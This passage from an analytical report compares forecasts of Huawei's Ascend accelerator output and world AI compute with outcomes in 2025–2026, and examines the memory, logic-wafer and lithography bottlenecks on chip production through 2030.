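The second may cover only the 910C. *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a late September 2025 Bloomberg report in Gulf News, says that Huawei had about 300,000 910Cs for 2025, a third of them reserved for its own cloud business and possibly some state projects. It also gives a total of up to 1 million dies. Each 910C uses two dies, so the 910Cs would take 600,000 and leave up to 400,000 for single-die 910Bs, making up to 700,000 accelerators in total. The brokerage Bernstein also estimated 700,000, with 350,000 of each type.

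The third count does not match SemiAnalysis's September report, which gives 805,000 for 2025. The count looks more like that report's forecast for 2026, though McGuire may have used an earlier estimate. McGuire's central assumption for 2025 is 400,000, and the high scenario is 800,000. McGuire describes the high scenario as double the highest public estimate, but SemiAnalysis had published almost the same number three months earlier.

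McGuire's main conclusion still holds despite the error, because even in the high scenario Huawei produces only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025. Doubling Huawei's output makes little difference to that comparison, but it matters a great deal when estimating how much compute Chinese companies have.

### 2026: close on Chinese memory, far off on the total

Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026. They thought its foreign HBM would run out by the end of 2025 and that CXMT would make only about 2 million stacks the next year, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. If logic production had been the only limit, Huawei could have made more than 5 million. Their forecast assumed no smuggling.

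Epoch's September 2026 estimate breaks down Huawei's output by memory source. The H100e and bandwidth columns below are based on the chips' published ratings.

| Memory | Chip | Accelerators | H100e | Total bandwidth, thousand TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower, probably not HBM | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 | 1,200 |
| HBM stockpiled, or smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 | 1,380 |
| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 | 960 |
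| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 | 320 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 | 3,860 |

The forecast for accelerators using Chinese HBM was close, at 250,000 to 300,000 against Epoch's 240,000. But those 240,000 were only 16% of Huawei's total. Of the other 1.26 million accelerators, 750,000 use slower memory, 280,000 use memory left in the stockpile, and 230,000 use memory smuggled in 2025 or 2026. The slower memory accounts for about 60% of the difference.

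Even the close match is partly a coincidence, because the two estimates describe different chips. The forecast was for 910Cs with eight HBM stacks each. Epoch assumes 950DTs with four newer stacks that hold more data, so its 240,000 accelerators contain fewer than a million stacks, less than half of SemiAnalysis's 2 million. Some of CXMT's stacks also go to other chip designers or are lost in packaging. The 950DTs have roughly the same total bandwidth as the forecast 910Cs, but only 50 to 60% of their arithmetic speed.

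Epoch's estimate of 240,000 accelerators also depends heavily on timing. It assumes that CXMT increases its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026, and that five months pass between starting a wafer and finishing an accelerator. A forecaster who applied the year-end rate to the whole year and ignored the delay would have predicted almost a million accelerators, about four times as many.

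Simpler forecasts came closer to the total. McGuire assumed 1 million Ascends in 2026 in the central case and 2 million in the high case, without modelling memory. Bloomberg's sources described a plan for 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of a new four-die chip. These forecasts did not explain where the memory would come from, but they also did not rule out sources that Huawei later used.

### What the slower memory cost

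Patel and colleagues considered slower memory but rejected it as unsuitable for leading language models and for answering queries at large scale. Ten days after they published, Huawei announced the 950PR, which it had clearly been developing for some time.

The type of memory in the 950PR is uncertain. Huawei calls it HiBL 1.0 and describes it as its own HBM. Epoch thinks it is closer to LPDDR, because CXMT could not have made enough HBM for hundreds of thousands of accelerators in early 2026. A picture said to be of the chip also shows the memory too far from the logic dies for HBM. It could also be a custom design between the two. A forecaster who accepted Huawei's label would count almost a million accelerators with Chinese HBM in 2026 and conclude that the HBM shortage was nearly over.

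The 950PR moves 1.6 terabytes a second to and from memory, compared with 3.2 for the 910C and 4 for the 950DT. This matters most when a model is writing its answer, because each step requires reading the model's active parameters again. DeepSeek's V4 model uses about 37 billion parameters at a time, or 37 gigabytes at one byte each. Reading them once would take 23 milliseconds on a single 950PR, 12 on a 910C and 9 on a 950DT. Real systems divide the work among many chips and serve many users at once, but bandwidth still limits this stage. Huawei aims the 950PR at reading prompts, which depends much less on bandwidth.

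In 2026 the 950PR adds 76% to the combined arithmetic speed of Huawei's other accelerators, but only 45% to their combined bandwidth. An H100e figure measures arithmetic speed, so it doesn't show the smaller gain in bandwidth. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the opposite problem with Nvidia's H20, which has little arithmetic speed but a lot of bandwidth. The H20 counts as only about 0.15 H100e, although it is arguably better than an H100 at answering queries.

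Patel and colleagues were wrong to leave the 950PR out of their production forecast, because Chinese companies evidently find it useful. ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order it, according to RTHK (2026), and Tom's Hardware reports that demand after V4's release raised its price by about 20%. Nvidia's sales in China had fallen to nothing, so these buyers had few alternatives and might have ordered the chip even if it were worse than one with HBM.

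The number of accelerators Huawei produces rises by 88% from 2025 to 2026, but its output measured in H100e rises by only 66%, from 530,000 to 880,000. The H100e figures are also based on the chips' rated performance. The 910C counts as 0.8 H100e, but McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that it performed only 60% as well as an H100.

### How firm is the figure of 1.5 million?

Half of Epoch's total, the 750,000 950PRs, is a company target taken from press reports of Huawei's plans. Epoch checked only that CXMT could plausibly supply the memory. Epoch notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report of 1.5 million expected Ascend shipments, but that expectation was also Huawei's own.

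The schedule is tight. In late March, RTHK reported that mass production of the 950PR would begin in April, while Epoch believes it had already started by then. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a new wafer into a packaged Ascend, so most wafers started after April would not become accelerators until 2027. The 950DT was not due until the fourth quarter. To make 320,000 of them in 2026, Huawei would have to produce them at a rate of more than a million a year from the start, unless it built up stock before the launch.

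Smuggling is the least certain part. Epoch looked at unusual revenue increases at two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, which allegedly smuggled HBM. It assumed that the extra sales were HBM at $15 a gigabyte and that 80% went to Huawei. Epoch calls the result highly speculative. Patel and colleagues had concluded in 2025 that this channel had closed, though they thought others might exist.

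Huawei's expected revenue gives some support to the total. Based on orders, Huawei expects $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, which would buy about 1.3 million accelerators at the previous year's average price. If Huawei sold 300,000 accelerators, the average price would have to be $40,000.

The supply of logic dies raises a more serious doubt. Each of Huawei's three 2026 chips has two logic dies, so 1.5 million accelerators need 3 million dies, before packaging losses. The plan Bloomberg described a year earlier had only 1.6 million, including dies already in stock. Smaller dies explain part of the difference. Each die in the 950 is about 400 mm², compared with 665 mm² in the 910C, so Epoch's estimate needs only about a third more silicon than the plan, assuming all the planned dies were the larger size.

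Estimates of SMIC's output also vary widely. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of up to 1.2 million Ascend dies in the last quarter of 2025, more than Bloomberg's sources expected for the whole year. According to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025), the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity to give Huawei priority. The government would not need to do this if advanced logic were plentiful. The evidence is still stronger that memory is the limit on Huawei's output, but the logic supply may be much smaller than SemiAnalysis's 5 million 910Cs implies.

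### Five errors

| Error | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out stockpiles | Counting only new Chinese HBM in 2025 | Almost no accelerators, against about 800,000 |
| Following a single input | Counting only logic in 2026 | More than 5 million, against 1.5 million |
| Assuming a fixed design | Requiring HBM in every 2026 Ascend | Misses 750,000 accelerators |
| Counting dies as chips | Reading Huawei's plan for 1.6 million dies as 1.6 million accelerators | More than double the 700,000 planned |
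| Reading a conditional forecast as a prediction | Forgetting that the 2026 forecast assumed no smuggling | Misses 230,000 accelerators |

Stockpiles can also make a forecast too high if it assumes that output will hold steady or grow as they shrink. Huawei produced about 600,000 910Cs in 2025, but Epoch expects only 430,000 in 2026 because the older HBM is running out. The stockpiled stacks cannot simply go into newer chips, because they hold 16 GB and even the smaller version of the 950DT needs 24 GB in each position. A forecast therefore has to find the limiting input for each product separately and then add up the resulting output.

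Forecasts based only on logic die output can be very high. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* includes a calculation in which SMIC processes 50,000 wafers a month and a fifth of the dies work. That would be enough for 400,000 910Cs a month, or 4.8 million a year, far more than Huawei had the memory to build.

The US government's estimate moved into the same range. In December 2025, six months after Kessler's testimony, the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. According to a report quoted in the House committee's letter, the decision took into account an estimate that Huawei's capacity for the 910C would rise to "a few million" in 2026. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, asked for the evidence behind the decision. Without that evidence, it is unclear whether the officials had considered memory, but a few million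 910Cs would have needed well over 16 million HBM stacks.

Dies are easily confused with finished chips. The same letter refers to nearly three million chips that TSMC made for a Huawei shell company, but these were dies, enough for at most 1.45 million 910Cs. The confusion can also make a bad forecast look good. The 1.6 million dies that Bloomberg reported for 2026 are close to Epoch's forecast of 1.5 million accelerators, but Huawei planned to make less than half that many accelerators. SemiAnalysis's report is also unclear about which it is counting. One passage forecasts that SMIC will produce 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs in 2025, while another estimates that all available logic could support 1.175 million Ascends.

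The redesign changed the logic requirement as well as the memory requirement, because smaller dies are less likely to be defective. In an example about phone chips, Epoch assumes a defect rate that would leave about 35% of 400 mm² dies working, but 18% of 665 mm² dies. A wafer also fits more of the smaller dies, so it would yield about 3.3 times as many working ones. A forecaster who used the 910C's dies to convert SMIC's wafers into accelerators would therefore have underestimated how many 950s the same wafers could supply.

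The no-smuggling condition explains only part of the 2026 miss, because Epoch's total without any smuggled memory would still be about 1.27 million, more than four times the forecast. Readers who wanted a prediction also needed to judge whether the condition would hold. Patel and colleagues themselves wrote that China had a very strong incentive to bring in foreign HBM, so a realistic prediction for 2026 should have included some smuggled memory.

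## Have forecasts that combine several inputs done better?

World production is easier to check than Huawei's, because Nvidia and its main suppliers report their revenue every quarter. Two forecasts of world production, from 2024 and 2025, modelled several inputs and correctly predicted that packaging and HBM would limit output in 2025. Neither predicted the shortage of 3 nm wafers in 2026, and the one that gave yearly totals has been slightly less accurate than extending the recent growth rate. A third calculation, from 2026, estimates the most production that the world's lithography machines could support in 2030.

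### Epoch AI's four limits

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024, begins with the growth in computation used to train the largest AI models, which had been about fourfold a year. If that growth continued, the largest training run in 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took. Epoch then estimated the largest run that each of four inputs would allow.

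| Input | Supply for one developer by 2030 | Largest training run, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100e | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (word fragments) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency, the minimum time each training step takes | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

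Epoch's forecast is the lowest of the limits set by each input, as in the minimum formula. Epoch expected power to be the tightest limit and chips the next tightest, and concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be possible. But the ranges overlap so much that another input could easily turn out to be the limit.

For power, Epoch started with about 40 GW of American data centre capacity and assumed it would grow 15% a year, reaching 90 GW in 2030. Uses other than AI would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI, ten times what AI data centres had at the end of 2023. If the best-supplied developer held a third of the AI capacity and put 80% of its share into one training run, the run would have about 8 GW.

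For chips, Epoch looked mainly at packaging and HBM. TSMC planned to expand packaging by 60% a year through 2026, and SK Hynix expected HBM demand to grow at the same rate. Epoch assumed that accelerator production would grow by 30% to 100% a year, the range of recent packaging expansions. It expected logic wafers to be plentiful, because the 2 million H100s forecast for 2024 would take only about 5% of TSMC's 5 nm capacity. Epoch considered that AI chips might one day take over TSMC's most advanced lines but left this out of its main forecast.

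The packaging estimate has held up well. At 60% growth a year, the 33,000–35,000 wafers a month then expected for the end of 2024 would rise to about 87,000 by the end of 2026. Epoch's current estimate is 90,000 to 110,000.

The power estimate was much too low. Growth from 3 GW to 30 GW implies about 6.5 GW of American AI capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch now estimates that all the AI chips sold worldwide by then would need about 30 GW. If the United States has half of the world's AI capacity, as Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* assumes, its share would be about 15 GW. Patel expected another 20 GW in 2026. Even if half of that is delayed, the United States should reach Epoch's 2030 figure about three years early.

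Epoch based its limit on what utilities and analysts expected data centres to use. Such forecasts describe expected demand, and buyers willing to pay more can often get more power. Epoch recognised this, calling its figure "arguably conservative" and calculating that building gas plants for H100s would add only about 20% to the cost of the hardware. Whether power is the main American limit today is still disputed. *Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) argues that it is, while *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) rejects one of the most widely repeated claims about delays.

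Nobody appears to have published a retrospective on the 2024 forecast. Its main conclusion is hard to test because the ranges for chips and for power across many sites each span a factor of 20 or more. The forecast also describes what developers could do, so a smaller training run in 2030 would not contradict it.

Sales so far allow a partial check of the chip estimate. Epoch's median was 100 million H100e for a single training run. If the developer owned a quarter of the world's accelerators and used 80% of them for training, the world total would be about 500 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales through 2025 at about 20 million. To reach 500 million by the end of 2030, that total would have to grow by a factor of 1.9 each year. It tripled in 2025, so Epoch's median for chips also looks low so far.

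### The compute forecast for AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario of very fast AI progress that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In a supplement to it, Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, predicted that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25 times a year and reach 100 million H100e by the end of 2027. This growth rate is the product of two others:

- Chip production, measured by the area of silicon, grows 1.65 times a year. Dean derives this from packaging and HBM.
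- Chip quality, measured by arithmetic speed per unit of area, grows 1.35 times a year. This extends a historical trend that Epoch AI measured, which Dean checked against Nvidia's announced and rumoured products.

The first rate also relies on judgement. TSMC and SK Hynix were each planning for growth of about 1.6 times a year, but packaging and HBM capacity had both grown about 2.5 times in 2024. Dean assumed that both would grow about twofold, then divided that rate by 1.2 because newer packages and taller memory stacks are harder to make. Packaging and HBM therefore grow at the same rate throughout the forecast, so Dean never has to determine which is scarcer.

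Dean considered a wafer shortage very unlikely before 2028. AI chips had used at most 3% of TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm output in 2023, so production could double every year and still use only about 40% of that output by 2027. After that, Dean expected wafer supply to slow production growth to a factor of about 1.25 a year.

Dean's forecast does not include power as a limit on output. Dean calculates how much electricity the chips will need and gets 15 GW worldwide for 2025, half of Epoch's later estimate. The error did not affect the chip forecast, but anyone who used the 15 GW figure to check whether there was enough power would have been too optimistic.

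Dean predicted a stock of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, close to Epoch's estimate of 20 million, but two errors partly cancelled out. Dean started from 8.5 million at the end of 2024, while Epoch's figures imply slightly under 7 million. Dean also expected the stock to grow 2.1 times during 2025, and it tripled. The gap in the starting figures may come partly from definitions, because Epoch has no data before 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google or 2024 for other designers. Most of Epoch's individual estimates could also be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so a 10% gap between forecast and outcome means little.

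The result also depends on whether the stock includes chips that data centres have not yet installed. Epoch estimates that about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. Dean's forecast was slightly too low as a count of chips sold, but 12 to 50% too high as a count of chips in use.

A forum post, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, criticises the forecast for almost ignoring China's own production. The omission hardly affects the world total, since Huawei made the equivalent of about 530,000 H100s in 2025, roughly 4% of world output. But the forecast's production model provides very little information about what China can make.

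The AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It found compute growth "mostly on pace", while overall progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted. It assessed compute as a whole, without separate assessments of packaging, memory or wafers.

The possible exception was the largest training run. AI Futures Project is very unsure, but its best guess is that no company had trained a substantially larger model than GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. If that is right, the largest run stopped growing while the world's compute tripled, so developers must have chosen to use their new chips for other things. A forecast of physical inputs could not have predicted that choice.

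### Would extending the trend have worked as well?

A trend forecast needs only a starting point and a growth rate. In April 2025, the same month as Dean's forecast, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reported that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months, which is growth by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Dean's estimates of world production rose by the same factor, from 2 million H100e in 2023 to 5 million in 2024. The table compares Dean's forecast with an extension of that trend from the same starting figures.

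| Millions of H100e | Made in 2025 | Made in 2026 | Total by end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's forecast | 11 | 25 | 40 |
| Growth of 2.5 times a year | 12.5 | 31 | 52 |
| Epoch AI's data | about 13 | about 33 | about 53 |

The bottom row is partly an estimate. The 2025 figure follows from the tripling of the stock to 20 million, but the 2026 figure assumes that growth continues to December at the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2024, also about 2.5 times a year. Company figures are consistent with this estimate. Epoch expects Nvidia alone to make 23 million H100e in 2026, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's TPUs in the third quarter, twice as much as in the second. Those shipments already exceed Dean's total for the whole industry.

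The simple trend did better in both years, though the difference in 2025 is too small to mean much. Part of Dean's shortfall for 2026 comes from chip quality, which Dean also extrapolated. Nvidia's average accelerator in 2026 has 3.9 times the arithmetic speed of an H100. If it has two dies of about the H100's size, each is nearly twice as fast as an H100, compared with the 1.64 times that Dean predicted for chips in general. Dean's packaging assumption was closer. At the midpoints of the estimates that Epoch AI uses, average packaging capacity in 2026 is about 3.3 times that in 2024. Dean's yearly doubling would have given 4 times, or 2.7 times after the allowance for harder manufacturing.

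Trend forecasts can also go wrong, because the result depends on which years the forecaster uses. Additions of computing power grew about sixfold in 2023, when H100 sales took off, and a forecast that extended that rate would have been far too high by 2025. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of an Epoch AI finding from January, gives growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022. Even this longer-term rate would bring the stock to 66 million H100e by the end of 2026, about a quarter more than now seems likely.

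Other forecasts that did not model chip inputs have done well too. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective on the work of Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, who forecast AI timelines from, among other things, how much companies would spend and how much computing each dollar would buy. The retrospective finds that they were "pretty close" on both and more or less predicted the data centre boom. (They badly underestimated improvements in algorithms.)

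Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* relied heavily on trends. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's predictions as on track. In a comment on *How did Leopold do?*, the same grader lists the pace of scaling and capital spending among them.

Simple trend forecasts worked partly because past growth reflects past bottlenecks. Production grew about 2.5 times a year while packaging was short and continued at a similar rate when HBM became scarce, because suppliers expanded whichever input was limiting production. A trend forecast assumes that they will keep doing so at the same speed. To improve on it, forecasters who model inputs have to identify, before the shortage shows up in the sales figures, an input that suppliers can't expand fast enough.

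Forecasts that combine several inputs have a mixed record. Dean and Epoch both correctly named packaging and HBM as bottlenecks for 2025, but these were already scarce when the forecasts were written. Both missed the new shortage of 3 nm wafers because they treated 3 nm and 5 nm wafers as one input. That hid the risk that most designers would move to 3 nm at about the same time. The mistake did not make Dean's total too high, partly because TSMC found ways to produce more 3 nm wafers.

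Modelling inputs has therefore not yet made forecasts of world output more accurate. It has mostly helped explain afterwards why production was limited, and for Huawei in 2026 a detailed memory model predicted the total less accurately than simpler estimates did. But there are only two years of data, and some newer forecasts are not independent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, for example, draws heavily on the one for AI 2027.

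### A ceiling from lithography machines

Patel thinks lithography is an input that suppliers cannot expand fast enough. ASML's EUV machines print the finest layers of both logic and memory chips, so Patel adds up the machine time that each needs instead of comparing separate ceilings. The calculation for 2030 goes as follows:

1. A gigawatt of Rubin chips needs about 2 million EUV exposures, of which the 3 nm wafers take 1.1 million.
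2. A machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it makes 75 × 8,760 × 0.9, or about 590,000 exposures a year.
3. Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4, which Patel rounds to 3.5 machines per gigawatt.
4. Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 machines. ASML can make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly over 100 a year by 2030, for a total of about 700.
5. With 3.5 machines per gigawatt, 700 machines can support 200 GW of new AI chips a year.

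The 200 GW figure is an upper bound for several reasons. It assumes that every machine is used for AI, although Patel expects some to be used for phone and PC chips. It counts machines delivered during 2030, which ASML ships in pieces that take many months to reassemble and test. Counting only the roughly 600 machines in place at the start of the year lowers the ceiling to about 170 GW. The calculation also assumes that the machines are divided between logic and memory fabs in the right proportion, and that packaging, power and all other inputs can support 200 GW, ten times the 20 GW that Patel expected the United States to add in 2026.

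Faster EUV machines could raise the limit. Patel ignores speed improvements for simplicity, though ASML is raising the power of its light source from 500 to 1,000 watts. If the average machine exposed 100 wafers an hour instead of 75, the limit would be about 267 GW. Chipmakers could also make AI chips on older 7 nm lines that use little or no EUV, but Patel considers this unlikely on a large scale because many small chips lose time and energy passing data to one another.

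The interviewer raised the broader objection that people have repeatedly announced that one bottleneck would cap AI compute, and companies have found a way around it. Patel replied that EUV machines are much harder to replace than power plants. Each contains about 18 specially coated mirrors, which Carl Zeiss makes in small numbers with highly specialised staff, and ASML's supply chain includes more than 10,000 companies. Many of these suppliers don't believe that demand will grow as fast as AI companies say, so they are expanding cautiously. This last point is weaker for 2030 than for 2027, because suppliers could change their minds by then.

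The table compares Patel's ceiling with the current trend. The trend column starts from the 20 GW expected in the United States in 2026, which is lower than the world total. It assumes that new computing power grows by a factor of 2.5 each year and that chips do 1.28 times as much arithmetic per watt each year, the long-run rate in Epoch's 2024 forecast. Patel does not give ASML's output for 2028 and 2029, so the table assumes 90 and 95 machines.

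| Year | EUV machines at year-end | Ceiling if AI gets all of them | New AI capacity on trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 345 | 99 GW | 20 GW |
| 2027 | 425 | 121 GW | 39 GW |
| 2028 | 515 | 147 GW | 76 GW |
| 2029 | 610 | 174 GW | 149 GW |
| 2030 | 710 | 203 GW | 291 GW |

In 2026 the ceiling is too far above actual production to help predict output. By 2030 the trend would need more machines than will exist, unless the machines become much faster or chips need fewer exposures. If AI gets only half of the machines, the trend reaches the limit in 2028, which fits Patel's view that lithography will become the main bottleneck in 2028 or 2029.

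Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that current trends could continue to the end of the decade, but lists shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons they might not. Epoch's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer to build. xAI finished its first 100,000-chip cluster in 122 days, while Meta's planned site of more than 1.5 GW will take four to five years.

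A lack of money could also slow growth before lithography does. Epoch AI expects annualised capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion in 2026, after growing about 70% a year. This spending already takes up most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies. None of the three forecasts treats spending as a limit. If growth slows in 2028, a forecaster will have to check whether EUV machines are fully booked or buyers have cut their orders before crediting Patel with predicting the slowdown.

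## Which input will limit China's output in each year to 2030?

The supply of Chinese-made HBM will probably limit China's output of HBM-based accelerators in 2027 and 2028. This forecast is uncertain because estimates of China's advanced logic capacity differ by more than a factor of two, and at the lowest estimate, logic capacity would limit output to close to the same level as HBM. By 2030, logic wafers or packaging could become the bottleneck instead if Chinese memory makers expand as fast as optimists expect.

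### From memory wafers to compute

The most detailed public forecast is Epoch AI's September 2026 model of Huawei, which derives output from HBM in six steps:

1. Take the wafers that CXMT devotes to HBM: 5,000 a month at the end of 2025, then 30,000, 55,000 and 100,000 at the end of 2026, 2027 and 2028.
2. Treat these as year-end rates, and allow five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing an accelerator.
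3. Give Huawei 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, 70% in 2027 and 65% in 2028, as other Chinese designers compete for it. Add all the output of XMC, which Epoch assumes makes a tenth as much.
4. Subtract the memory lost in manufacturing and packaging.
5. Divide by the memory in each accelerator.
6. Convert the accelerators to H100e.

The table fills in the intermediate steps, assuming that capacity grows in a straight line between year-ends.

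| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT's HBM wafers a month at year-end | 30,000 | 55,000 | 100,000 |
| Average a month behind the year's accelerators | 9,000 | 32,000 | 60,000 |
| Wafers for Huawei in the year, including XMC's | 90,000 | 310,000 | 540,000 |
| Usable HBM for Huawei, million GB | 23 | about 115 | about 270 |
| Compute, H100e | 120,000 | 400,000–600,000 | about 1 million |

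The 270 million GB follows from one of Epoch's examples, in which ten times Huawei's domestic HBM supply in 2028 would cost over $40 billion at $15 a gigabyte. For 2027, the table uses an assumed amount of memory per wafer, halfway between the amounts for the other two years. The range covers the 144 GB and 96 GB versions of the Ascend 950DT.

A million H100e would be about 1% of the compute Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2028. The share is 3.2% when measured by memory bandwidth. If other Chinese designers got as much compute from each gigabyte of HBM as Huawei does, the national total from domestic HBM would be about 1.5 million H100e.

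Huawei's wafers grow sixfold in two years, but its usable memory grows twelvefold, so each wafer has to produce twice as much usable memory. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), the source of the wafer figures, estimates that 35% of CXMT's HBM3 dies pass testing and that 70% of the stacks then survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25%. Raising the share of dies that pass testing to 70% would double the output. This is possible, since established makers get 85 to 90% on a comparable DRAM process. However, CXMT may skip HBM3 for the harder HBM3E, and taller stacks fail more often.

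### Will CXMT make that much HBM?

CXMT has little commercial reason to follow this schedule. According to Wang and colleagues, ordinary DRAM gives it more than three times as many bits per wafer as HBM, at a much higher margin. In its share offering prospectus, CXMT allots RMB 29.5 billion to DRAM production and research and does not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues assume the government will push CXMT towards HBM anyway.

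The latest news doesn't change those incentives. In November, DIGITIMES's *Weekly news roundup* (2026) reported sharply higher revenue at CXMT, plans for growth in 2027, and a new DRAM cell design due in products around the end of 2026. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, expects memory supply to catch up with demand in the middle or at the end of 2028 (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*). If that lowers the price of ordinary DRAM, CXMT will have more reason to make HBM, but too late to add much to accelerator production in 2028.

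Equipment is a second obstacle. Grunewald and Akula (2026), in *High-Bandwidth Memory*, cite an analysis concluding that CXMT has probably bought enough tools to make HBM through 2026 or 2027. The largest increase in Epoch's schedule, from 55,000 wafers to 100,000, comes after that. Chinese toolmakers may supply some of the missing equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* names three that are developing machines to assemble HBM stacks.

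CXMT could also exceed the schedule. Wang and colleagues expect it to have total capacity for 500,000 DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2028, so 100,000 for HBM would be a fifth of the total. If the government raised that share to two fifths and CXMT had the tools, the memory limit on Huawei's output would double to about 2 million H100e.

Grunewald and Akula are already more optimistic than Epoch about 2026. They estimate that Chinese firms could make about 7 million units of HBM, enough for some 600,000 accelerators with eight stacks each if 70% of packages work. They call the units "dies", but the arithmetic works only if each unit is a finished stack. Epoch's figures imply about 1.5 million stacks for the whole country.

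Timing could explain much of that difference. Without its adjustments for year-end rates and the five-month lag, Epoch's estimate would be about 6 million stacks. Grunewald and Akula don't publish a wafer schedule, so timing is only one possible explanation. They also describe their estimate as highly uncertain. If they are right, the memory shortage is easing about a year earlier than Epoch expects.

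### The optimistic case for 2030

For 2030, Epoch makes a rougher calculation. It assumes that China reaches 2 million DRAM wafers a month, well above an outside estimate of 1.4 million, and uses 30% of them for HBM. China would then make 18 times as many HBM wafers as in late 2026, enough for Huawei to produce 12 to 18 million H100e. Even then, Huawei's output would be 12 to 18% of what Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2028.

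Epoch considers a tenfold increase in CXMT's HBM wafers reasonable. Scaling the result in proportion gives about 7 to 10 million H100e.

More memory explains only part of the jump from 1 million H100e in 2028. Huawei's 2028 chips need about 270 GB of HBM for each H100e. For 2030, Epoch assumes an Ascend 980 with eight times the arithmetic speed of the 950 and 384 GB of memory, or 96 GB for each H100e. Nearly a factor of three of the increase therefore comes from chip specifications that Huawei has not yet published.

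### What the gap with Nvidia consists of

Epoch splits Nvidia's lead into the amount of usable HBM each company gets and the compute each pairs with a gigabyte of it.

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei, domestic HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total compute | about 200× | about 100× |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71× | 32× |

The third row is the product of the first two. Usable HBM depends on access to wafers and the yield from them, and Nvidia's suppliers lead on both. Nvidia's lead in usable HBM shrinks because Chinese production starts from almost nothing. Its lead in compute per gigabyte grows because it is moving to much faster chips without adding much memory.

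Epoch describes this as a shift in Huawei's constraint from memory supply to chip performance. This describes the causes of the gap, but HBM is still the binding input in Epoch's model in 2028, because an extra HBM stack would raise Huawei's output and an extra logic wafer alone would not. Memory supply also still explains slightly more of the gap than chip performance does that year.

Nvidia's 9× lead per gigabyte also depends on how much memory it puts in each chip. Epoch assumes 256 GB for the Rubin Ultra, but Nvidia once planned a terabyte and may ship the chip with as little as 192 GB. With a terabyte and the same speed, the lead per gigabyte would be little more than 2×. Nvidia would also make far fewer chips from the same supply of memory, so its lead in total compute would shrink too.

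### When would logic wafers run short?

Epoch assumes that HBM is the binding input, so its model can't show when another input would become the bottleneck. It notes that its figures are upper bounds if logic or packaging runs short first. Testing the assumption requires calculating how much logic the forecast accelerators need.

A wafer holds roughly 140 dies of 400 mm², the size used in the Ascend 950. If 35% work, as in Epoch's phone-chip example, a wafer yields about 50 usable dies. The 950 has two dies and about half the speed of an H100. Its successor, the 960, doubles the speed on the same SMIC process, so it probably needs about twice the silicon. The 2030 figure below allows for a 20% denser process, and all three rows assume that 80% of packages work.

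| Year | Compute from domestic HBM, H100e | Logic wafers a month for Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 400,000–600,000 | 3,000–5,000 |
| 2028 | about 1 million | about 8,000 |
| 2030, optimistic case | 12–18 million | 80,000–125,000 |

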